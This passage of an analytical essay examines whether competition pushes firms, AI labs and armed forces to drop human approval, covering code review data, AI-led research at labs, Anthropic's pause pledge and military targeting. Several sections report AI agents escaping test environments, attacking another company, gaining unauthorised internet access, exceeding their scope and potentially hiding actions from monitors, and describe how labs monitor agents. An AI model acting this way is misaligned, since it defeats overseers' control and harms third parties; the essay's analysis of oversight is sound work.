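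At least three things could explain why reversals did not rise. The AI reviewers may have caught as many mistakes as the people they replaced. The human reviewers may never have caught many, in which case the company gave up little by using fewer of them. Or the mistakes may still be in the code. Only the third explanation would be a reason to worry about the company's decision, and the study cannot rule it out.

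A pull request without a reviewer also doesn't make the AI fully autonomous. A developer usually asked for the change and may have read the code before submitting it, and the company can reverse most changes later. The study shows that review by a second person became less common, but not how often the developer who submitted the code had read it carefully.

Competition may have been behind the company's target, but He and colleagues do not examine this. Similar changes have occurred where competition for customers is weaker. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and often contribute to. Most pull requests made with AI closed without explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors who owned little of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for code written without AI.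 Volume and convenience can therefore reduce consultation even when no rival threatens to take customers.

Reviewers sometimes work harder on AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from AI. At the company that He et al. studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. More care per review raises c, the cost of asking, which gives companies another reason to ask less often.

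### More code, but few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined a larger group of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two produced afterwards. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work on a task alone. Adopting all of them had these effects:

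| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the AI's output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value this far below 1 means that extra code is of little use without more human work.

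A simple version of their model makes this concrete. If code X and human effort L both start at 1 and matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½X⁻³ + ½L⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%, because people can handle only a limited amount. Doubling human effort as well would raise the maximum to about 2.5 times the original output.

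This gives the rejoinder some support. Once AI has made code abundant, a company gains much more from speeding up the human stages, and skipping review is one way to do that. Another is to move people to those stages. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends shifting resources to the end of the process, including merging, releasing and maintaining software. That would make more people available to consult.

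Review is also only part of what slows releases. Developers have to test a product, polish it and find out what customers want, and people still do some of these tasks because AI does them badly. The study does not separate the time people spend approving code from the time they spend on other work, so dropping every approval might speed up releases much less than the model suggests.

More releases also may not attract more customers. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's. Starting in 2025, the number of new apps grew in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The data leave out software that companies buy or build for their own use, and customers may take longer than three months to discover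 a good app. Still, if publishing more software attracts few additional users, a company has less to gain from publishing it without review.

### How much business would a careful firm lose?

None of these studies measures how many customers a firm loses because it continues to consult people. The study by He and colleagues follows one company and does not report its sales or compare it with a competitor. Demirer and colleagues measure how much people use new apps but not how carefully anyone reviewed the code. To estimate this loss directly, researchers would have to compare rival firms with similar products and different review practices, and see whether customers switched between them.

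A rough calculation suggests that dropping human code review would save little in wages alone. Suppose each developer reviews 44 pull requests a month, about as many as the average developer was submitting by the end of He and colleagues' study, and spends 20 minutes on each. That takes nearly 15 hours, or about 9% of a 160-hour month. A rival that dropped human review completely could do the same work with about 9% fewer developers. If developers account for a quarter of its costs, it would save a little over 2%. Few business customers would change supplier for a 2% discount, and one serious outage could drive away more customers than the discount attracted.

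A rival would save even less by skipping review if people reviewed only the riskiest fifth of the changes. At the same 20 minutes each, review would take each developer about three hours a month, and skipping it would save less than 0.5% of the rival's costs. If each review took an hour, reviewing everything would take more than a quarter of each developer's time and cost nearly 7% of the firm's budget. A firm in a market with thin margins could struggle to sustain that, but reviewing only the riskiest fifth would still cost less than 1.5%.

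The delay caused by human review could matter more than the reviewers' wages. If review holds up a new feature for two days, most customers won't notice, because they don't install or learn new features that quickly. Taking two days to fix a security flaw that criminals are already exploiting is much worse, so a company might reasonably let AI release the fix first and have a person check it afterwards. But the company would then be responding to an attacker, not a competitor, and it could keep reviewing everything else.

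## AI developers and the cost of pausing

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have more reason to hurry than ordinary software companies do. They use their own AI to develop its successors, so a company that gets ahead may work faster from then on. Their products are also very close in quality. Stanford's research institute HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. OpenAI's model was 22 points behind Anthropic's, so voters would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53% of the time. If competition removes humans from decisions in any civilian industry besides trading, it should do so in AI development.

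### How much research the companies delegate

In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, the company estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind these figures, which the research group Epoch AI developed. It has six levels, including these:

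| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI |
| AL3 | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, develops and tests a solution and deploys it, with no person involved |

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down, and Claude runs 40 experiments and proposes a fix. The researcher chose the question and can reject the fix, but Claude did not consult her about the experiments. The 26% therefore measures how often people have handed over most of the steps in a task, though they may still decide what happens at the end.

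Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. A model might give Claude too much credit, for example if a researcher corrected Claude in a conversation that nobody recorded. A constant bias would inflate both the February and August figures, so the rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

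OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less than people did. Yet people still had to intervene at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used AI to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out uncertain outcomes.

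If those interventions were necessary, OpenAI would lose more than half of its successes on such tasks by leaving the agents alone. It would soon bear most of that loss itself, so it has little reason to stop steering them even if a rival does. This incentive will weaken as agents improve. OpenAI says people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, but it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

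### A billion decisions a month

Agents already do far more inside these companies than people could review. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month. Spending one minute reviewing each decision would take more than 100,000 full-time reviewers, which no company would pay for, whatever its rivals did.

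Anthropic instead has an automated monitor check every action before it takes effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A separate system looks at the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that people see roughly one in every one to two million this way. Because the agent has already acted by then, people are auditing its decisions rather than being consulted on them. Researchers who supervise their own agents presumably notice some problems too, but the figures don't include those.

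People review Anthropic's finished code more closely, and competitive pressure could be stronger at this stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

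As with the bookkeeping firm's payment files, review takes up a larger share of the time once AI speeds up the rest of the work. If a change takes half an hour to write and two hours to review, dropping review makes the team five times faster. But if every change must also wait five hours for an experiment, dropping review makes the team only 36% faster. OpenAI says that computing power also limits its progress and may become a more important limit. A developer that skips human review may therefore gain much less speed than the growth in the amount of code written suggests.

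### What outsiders can check

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, independently reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. It concluded that the report's evidence on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

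Anthropic later gave METR much better access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises the results as showing that Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. If this is right, the race is speeding up because the companies are delegating more research to AI.

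METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out with most of its most informative evidence redacted. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable for a company with close rivals, but it means competition also makes it harder for outsiders to find out how much control people have kept.

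### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A change in Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest sign that rivalry weakens restraint. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, describes how Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if its models became dangerously capable before it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing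 ahead".

In the two-firm game, a firm that consults people prevents the harm its own mistakes would cause. Anthropic's argument goes further, because it holds that restraint by one developer may prevent very little harm. Suppose a pause removes a risk of 10 from Anthropic's models, but its customers move to a careless rival and add 8 to the risk from that rival's models. The pause reduces the total risk by only 2, while Anthropic bears its full cost. The danger of this argument is that every developer can use it, and if each believes that its rivals are the careless ones, all will continue.

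Anthropic also said that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore weakened its commitment in response to expected losses, before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

The change may matter less than it appears to. The old pledge had an exception if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and they note that it kept its existing safeguards. They also see some merit in another of Anthropic's reasons, that a company facing a pause has an incentive to deny that its models have become dangerous. The biggest change was to the default. Anthropic used to plan strong safeguards that it could relax if others had weaker ones, whereas it now promises less and will do more if others do or if it has a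 clear lead.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in some circumstances. One is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Another is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but Anthropic has not yet matched them. Both conditions are hard to meet. For the second, if there were five competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. Anthropic also says on its policy page that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

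Although Anthropic gave up a promise about what people would decide, it kept people in its largest decisions and added more of them. The chief executive and a designated safety officer must approve each report on the risks of the company's models. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of other developers, its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

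*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, soon after the policy change, Anthropic stated in a prospectus on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Reaching such a threshold could have required a pause or very expensive safeguards under the old policy, whereas under the new one Anthropic promises security projects, detailed logs of its AI development and a published account of the risks. The announcement fits the argument that companies are more candid when candour has milder consequences for them, although a company that wants to sell shares to the public also has legal reasons to disclose this information.

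### The pauses of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that competition does not always prevent AI companies from pausing. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, on its latest models intended for deployment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was moving resources towards safety. Anthropic announced the same month that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

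OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the pause also covered the company's internal use of these models.

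Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This probably cost more than an 11-day pause, since customers who wanted a better model could turn to a rival. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI could have lost customers by selling it. The decision may show restraint under pressure, but it may equally support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that poorly controlled AI makes little business sense.

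### How much a pause costs

OpenAI's figures suggest that it lost fairly little research during at least one of these restrictions. On 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure environments. Over the following week, in the training OpenAI analysed, its use of computing power fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

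OpenAI concludes that computing power naturally moves to other uses when new controls restrict one kind of work. The company therefore loses less by holding back, but holding back also does less to slow AI progress, because experiments on other models can still produce ideas that are later used in the restricted one.

It is harder to tell whether anyone lost ground to a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training that summer, so neither held back while the other carried on entirely as before. Anthropic was making faster progress by the autumn, but METR attributes most of it to AI's contribution to research and not to OpenAI's pauses. The public incidents also gave both companies a reason to stop that had little to do with competition, since carrying on as before could have lost them the trust of customers and regulators. In the terms of the two-firm game, the incidents raised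 s for a while. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if it found a serious problem that nobody else knew about and its rivals kept training.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If it had done no research on those days, it would have fallen 25 days behind a rival that continued. If asking people about each important decision slowed its research by 20%, it would fall another 73 days behind each year. If research speeds up as models improve, each lost day would also mean more lost progress. A company could therefore accept an occasional pause and still be unwilling to adopt permanent human review. Clark reports that about 1,337 AI company employees have asked the US government to support international efforts to set the pace of automated AI development. This suggests that many insiders don't expect companies acting alone to show lasting restraint.

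When OpenAI resumed training, it described tighter network restrictions, software fixes and better systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. People had decided when to stop and restart, but they did not start approving the agents' individual actions. This resembles financial markets, where people set limits and computers enforce them. The arrangement depends on the automated monitors working. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, disclosed a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A person who reviews only what a monitor escalates could not have noticed the missing actions. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups have not verified this.

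## Armed forces and the speed of combat

Armed forces have less time to consult people than AI developers, who fall 11 days behind if they pause for 11 days. A warship may sink if it waits 11 seconds for permission to fire at an incoming missile. No authority can make all rival states keep human approval, and a defeated army cannot win back its losses next quarter as a company can. We should therefore expect competition to remove humans from combat decisions if it removes them from decisions anywhere outside financial markets.

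### The argument from speed

Military planners often describe fighting as a repeating cycle of four steps: observe what is happening, orient by working out what it means, decide on a response, and act. A side with a shorter cycle acts more often, and its opponent has to act on information that is already out of date.

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, applies this to AI. Software can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but people still take as long as ever to decide. An adversary that lets machines complete the whole cycle would be much faster than a side that waits for human approval, even if both had equally good AI. Suppose each side's AI takes two seconds per cycle, but one side also has an officer who takes 20 seconds to approve each action. In a minute, that side acts fewer than three times, while the other acts 30 times.

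As with code review, better AI increases the human share of the delay. The officer's 20 seconds are about 3% of a ten-minute cycle but 91% of a 22-second one. In the two-firm game, this corresponds to a very large *a*, the amount a side gains by skipping consultation while its rival keeps consulting.

The argument works only if a fight consists of many short turns. If an artillery battery has to wait four hours for ammunition, a 20-second approval lengthens its cycle by about 0.1%. The Cipher Brief piece accepts that people should make most military decisions, including those in planning, logistics and intelligence analysis, and limits its case to situations where the difference in speed between attack and defence decides the outcome.

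Speed is also only one of the reasons that armed forces have for giving decisions to machines. Officials often mention several together:

| Pressure | What people did before | What machines do now |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to react | Officers ordered each shot at an incoming missile; analysts found and fixed software flaws | Air defences can detect, track and fire automatically; AI finds flaws and proposes fixes |
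| Jammed radio links | A pilot watched a video feed and steered the drone to its target | Some drones complete an attack, or look for a target, after losing contact |
| Too few operators | One pilot flew one drone | One person can supervise several drones |
| Too many possible targets | Analysts identified and checked targets individually | Software combines intelligence and proposes lists of targets |

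Armies compete on decision speed only when they lack time to react. A drone pilot with a reliable radio link could often spend a full minute choosing a target without being at a disadvantage against an enemy whose drones choose in a second. Armies could use better radios or more staff to relieve the other pressures to automate, while keeping a person involved in the decision.

### Missile defence and cyber defence

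Missile defence is the clearest case in which a person is too slow. Suppose a ship first detects a missile 15 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, arrives in 50 seconds, which leaves an officer some time to decide. One travelling at 900 metres a second arrives in about 17 seconds. If several missiles arrive together, one officer can't assess each one.

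According to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, automatic air defences react faster than human operators and have been in service for over 20 years. By one estimate, 89 countries have them. Britain uses Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that defends against missiles and aircraft. There is good evidence for this kind of autonomy, since many navies and armies have independently chosen it and an incoming missile leaves little time to react.

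These weapons also suggest that automating one decision doesn't necessarily lead to automating others. Navies have had them for decades, yet officers still decide where a ship goes, when to switch on its automatic defences and whether to attack another ship. An incoming missile is fairly easy to recognise, and shooting it down usually harms nobody. Few other military decisions are both so urgent and so clear.

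The time available for cyber defence is shrinking quickly. The Cipher Brief piece cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. This average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to an hour later in 2026 and to a minute by 2028.

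Suppose an engineer takes half an hour to review each fix an AI proposes. If attackers need a day to exploit the flaw, her review takes up about 2% of that time. If they need an hour, it takes up half, and if they need only a minute, the attack can begin before she finishes. If the projections are right, human review could therefore become impractical within a few years.

The tracker measures how fast attackers are, but not how much of the defenders' delay comes from human review. An organisation that takes three days to test and install a fix would gain little by dropping a half-hour human review. Projecting from a year to a minute also assumes that the trend will continue despite obstacles that haven't mattered before, such as the time an attacker needs to find vulnerable computers. There is fairly good evidence that attacks are getting faster, but much weaker evidence that human approval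 is what makes defenders lose.

Cyber defenders, unlike a ship's crew, can also undo many of their actions, so an AI system could disconnect a suspicious computer at once and then ask a person whether to reconnect it. If the system was wrong, an employee loses an hour of work. Shutting down a hospital's network could do far more damage, so a sensible defender would set different rules for it. By the definitions used here, even the quick disconnection is full autonomy over one class of decisions, but it leaves people in charge of most of what follows.

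### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Small attack drones usually depend on a radio link to a pilot. In Ukraine, Russian jamming often breaks this link. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones can increasingly choose their own targets when this happens.

A drone that loses contact with its pilot can use AI in two ways. It can keep following a tank the pilot has already selected, much as an older guided missile would, or it can search an area and select a tank itself. In the first case, the pilot has decided to attack that tank. In the second, the pilot has decided only to send the drone, and nobody reviews its choice of target.

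Ukraine's Saker Scout belongs to the second group, at least in capability. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that it uses computer vision to find and strike 47 categories of military equipment, as well as infantry. The newspaper says Russia is thought to use Lancet drones similarly, though the extent of human involvement is unclear. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) says the deaths of three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026 were reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement.

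There is reasonable evidence that drones able to choose their own targets exist, and some evidence that armies have used them, but we don't know how often the drones make that choice. Investigators who recover a drone may be able to tell what its software could do, but it is much harder to tell whether a pilot had selected the target. Manufacturers may also have reason to exaggerate what their products can do, and armies may prefer to say that a person was in control.

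The advantage in these cases comes from overcoming jamming and has little to do with quick decisions. Suppose jamming defeats 70 of every 100 drones that need a pilot until the end. An army whose drones can finish alone may get up to 70 more attacks from each hundred, and it would still get nearly all of them if the software took a minute longer than a pilot to decide. Overcoming jamming can be a stronger incentive than speed, because the attack often couldn't happen without autonomy.

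A technical change could also weaken this incentive. Both armies fly some drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't interrupt, so a pilot can stay in control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, so it doesn't solve the problem everywhere. No comparable invention would give a person more time to stop a fast missile.

### Too few operators, too many targets

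An army that has more drones than trained pilots can use more of the drones at once if each pilot supervises several. If each drone needs a decision every 20 minutes and each decision takes one minute, a pilot with ten drones would spend half her time on decisions. With 20 drones she would be fully occupied, and with 40 she could answer only half the requests. The army could then train more pilots, fly fewer drones or let the drones make some decisions alone.

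This pressure resembles the ordinary business problem of paying for reviewers. It raises *c*, the cost of consultation, and an army can reduce that cost by asking only about the hardest cases. War on the Rocks reports that Britain's new investment plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, and that AI in Ukraine and Iran has freed people for more complex operations. We can't infer from either report how many drones one person can supervise before her decisions get worse, and there is less evidence for this pressure than for the other three.

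Software can also identify more targets than analysts can check. In a second briefing, POST describes DELTA, a Ukrainian system that shares battlefield information and helps units plan their fire. Ukraine's digital ministry said DELTA supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. This is a wartime government's claim about its own system, and supporting a strike can mean only showing an officer a map.

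Even if the figure is right, proper review is still possible. Spending 15 minutes on each of 2,000 strikes a day would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts, which is a small number for an army of hundreds of thousands. Checking every target that software proposes would take far more, but an army needs to check only those it intends to attack. An army that gives its reviewers a few seconds for each strike has usually chosen to employ too few of them, or wants to strike before they can finish a proper review.

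Britain's plans involve both the number of targets and the speed of striking them. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026 by the London defence research institute RUSI, describes a programme to connect the armed forces' sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The first working version was due in 2026, and the programme's planners want to act "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries" by 2030. Faster delivery of information could give officers more time to think, or it could lead commanders to expect more strikes from the same officers. RUSI recommends balancing assurance with operational pace, which suggests that its researchers think the two could conflict.

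### Lavender and the Minab school

The Cipher Brief piece asks what human reviewers of AI targeting actually do, since repeating the machine's work would lose much of the benefit of using it. A reviewer can check the few facts that matter most, such as whether a building is still in military use, without redoing the whole analysis. But she needs time and independent information to do this.

The best-known allegation that human review was only nominal concerns Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. In 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It said officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man, although a sample check had found that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. Israel's military denied using AI to identify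 militants. It described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, the approvals were almost certainly nominal. Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would have taken about 6,200 hours, which 26 officers could have worked in six weeks. The magazine also reported that the army often attacked these men at home, where a strike could usually have waited ten minutes. Pressure to attack many targets and a willingness to accept civilian deaths would therefore explain the short reviews better than a race against a faster enemy.

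War on the Rocks reports that Amnesty International and an independent United Nations commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, partly through the reported use of Lavender. Israel denies this. The allegation concerns both how the software worked and what commanders permitted. More careful reviewers would have prevented mistaken identifications but would not have changed a rule that allowed many bystanders to die in an attack on one militant.

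Another disputed case is a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab during the 2026 war. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. War on the Rocks says the strike allegedly relied on out-of-date data, and that an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target while human reviewers missed the error. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* discusses a Bloomberg investigation that drew on anonymous US officials. The campaign group noted that the official report had yet to appear, so the role of AI remains uncertain.

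If old data was the cause, a second person's approval might not have saved the school. A reviewer who consulted the same database would have seen the same outdated information, so she would have needed a recent image or an independent source. People can make this error without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps. The school was a fixed building, so commanders probably had time for another check unless they had another reason to hurry.

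### British policy

The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It does not require a person to approve each target. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, Britain said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. But it defined these as weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. A weapon that selects its own targets could therefore be fully autonomous in the sense used here but not under Britain's definition, if the Ministry considered the human involvement appropriate.

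In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop but that Britain must be able to remove the human when required, "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". He said this was consistent with existing policy and pointed out that some British missiles can already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey told the newspaper that removing people from targeting could strain the legal frameworks that govern responsibility and civilian protection.

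Armed forces can have the option of removing humans from decisions without always using it. For example, a warship's crew can switch its guns to automatic when missiles approach and switch them back afterwards. But Carns's reason is too broad, because an enemy's decision to remove humans doesn't by itself put Britain at a disadvantage. If Russian drones choose their own targets because Ukraine jams their radios, British officers with a working link can still approve strikes without being at a disadvantage. They would be at a disadvantage only where the enemy's machines could act before they answered.

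Ministry slides released in November 2026 go further than Carns, with the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". This could describe selective consultation, if the system had to ask a person about every exceptional case before acting, or it could mean that people get involved only after something has gone wrong. The slides don't set policy, and officials may have been describing an ambition for some tasks and not for lethal force. Even so, the phrase means that someone has to justify keeping a human involved, which reverses the usual presumption, shared by Carns, that removing the human needs justification.

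The Ministry's public position has remained more cautious. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use force. He also said weapons that detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement. These requirements could both be met by a person who sets limits for a mission but doesn't see the individual targets.

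Britain is also paying for software that speeds up human decisions. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* describes four-year contracts with 26 companies under Asgard, a programme with more than £1 billion in funding. The contracts concern the "Decide" stage, between finding a target and striking it. The Ministry of Defence calls the products decision support, but critics expect faster targeting to kill more civilians. The Ministry has an outside ethics advisory panel, but its *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record that the panel met in December for the first time since February, though the Ministry had gone through major reforms in between.

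### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department last rewrote in 2023. It requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most new weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The 2023 text exempts from this review some human-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against very fast or numerous attacks, where the argument from speed is strongest.

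The US revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to The Straits Times, the revised doctrine says that humans currently start each action, but it envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

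The doctrine describes a possible future, so it doesn't show that American forces have stopped approving strikes. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official says that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This leaves open which decisions the department considers critical. If it applied the term only to the start of an operation, people could formally stay in the loop while machines made every decision after that.

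In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, so the requirements described here are those in force that summer. The update was harder because people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. A loose definition would make it hard to tell whether a new policy had weakened human control.

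The Pentagon then announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, intended to address an acquisition system that doesn't keep pace with technological change (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). Two months later, it issued guidance to get the command established (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). These steps suggest that the United States wants more autonomous weapons sooner, but they don't indicate how often people will approve what the weapons do.

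Anthropic tried to set a stricter limit through its contract. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might be important for national defence but said current AI was not reliable enough for them. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court.

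OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said preserved human responsibility for the use of force. The dispute shows that one supplier's refusal can have little effect when the customer can turn to a competitor. The pressure on Anthropic came from a customer that was unwilling to let a supplier decide the question, rather than from an army losing a battle because it consulted people. Anthropic objected that the weapons would not work well enough, and if that is right, a force that used them might harm itself.

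### Why AI could make human judgement more valuable

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make the main theoretical case against removing people. They treat AI as a tool for prediction, meaning filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a tank. A decision also needs data and judgement about which outcomes matter and how much. When prediction becomes easier, good data and sound judgement become more valuable.

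Whether an army can automate a decision then depends on the quality of its data and on how clearly people can state what they want beforehand:

| | Clear judgement | Difficult judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Automation can work | People and machines should work together |
| Poor data | Automation is premature | People should decide |

Missile defence mostly belongs in the top left, because radar gives useful data about a fast object heading for the ship and the crew certainly wants to stop it. A drone that hunts tanks may belong in the bottom left. Its commander knows what she wants destroyed, but smoke, decoys and jamming degrade the data, and both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed tanks. Deciding whether to attack a command post beside a hospital requires a difficult judgement even with perfect images.

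Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to respond when an army depends on AI, since they have reason to corrupt its data or create situations that the designers did not foresee. The faster side may therefore not always win, because a machine that acts 30 times a minute can repeat a mistake at the same rate.

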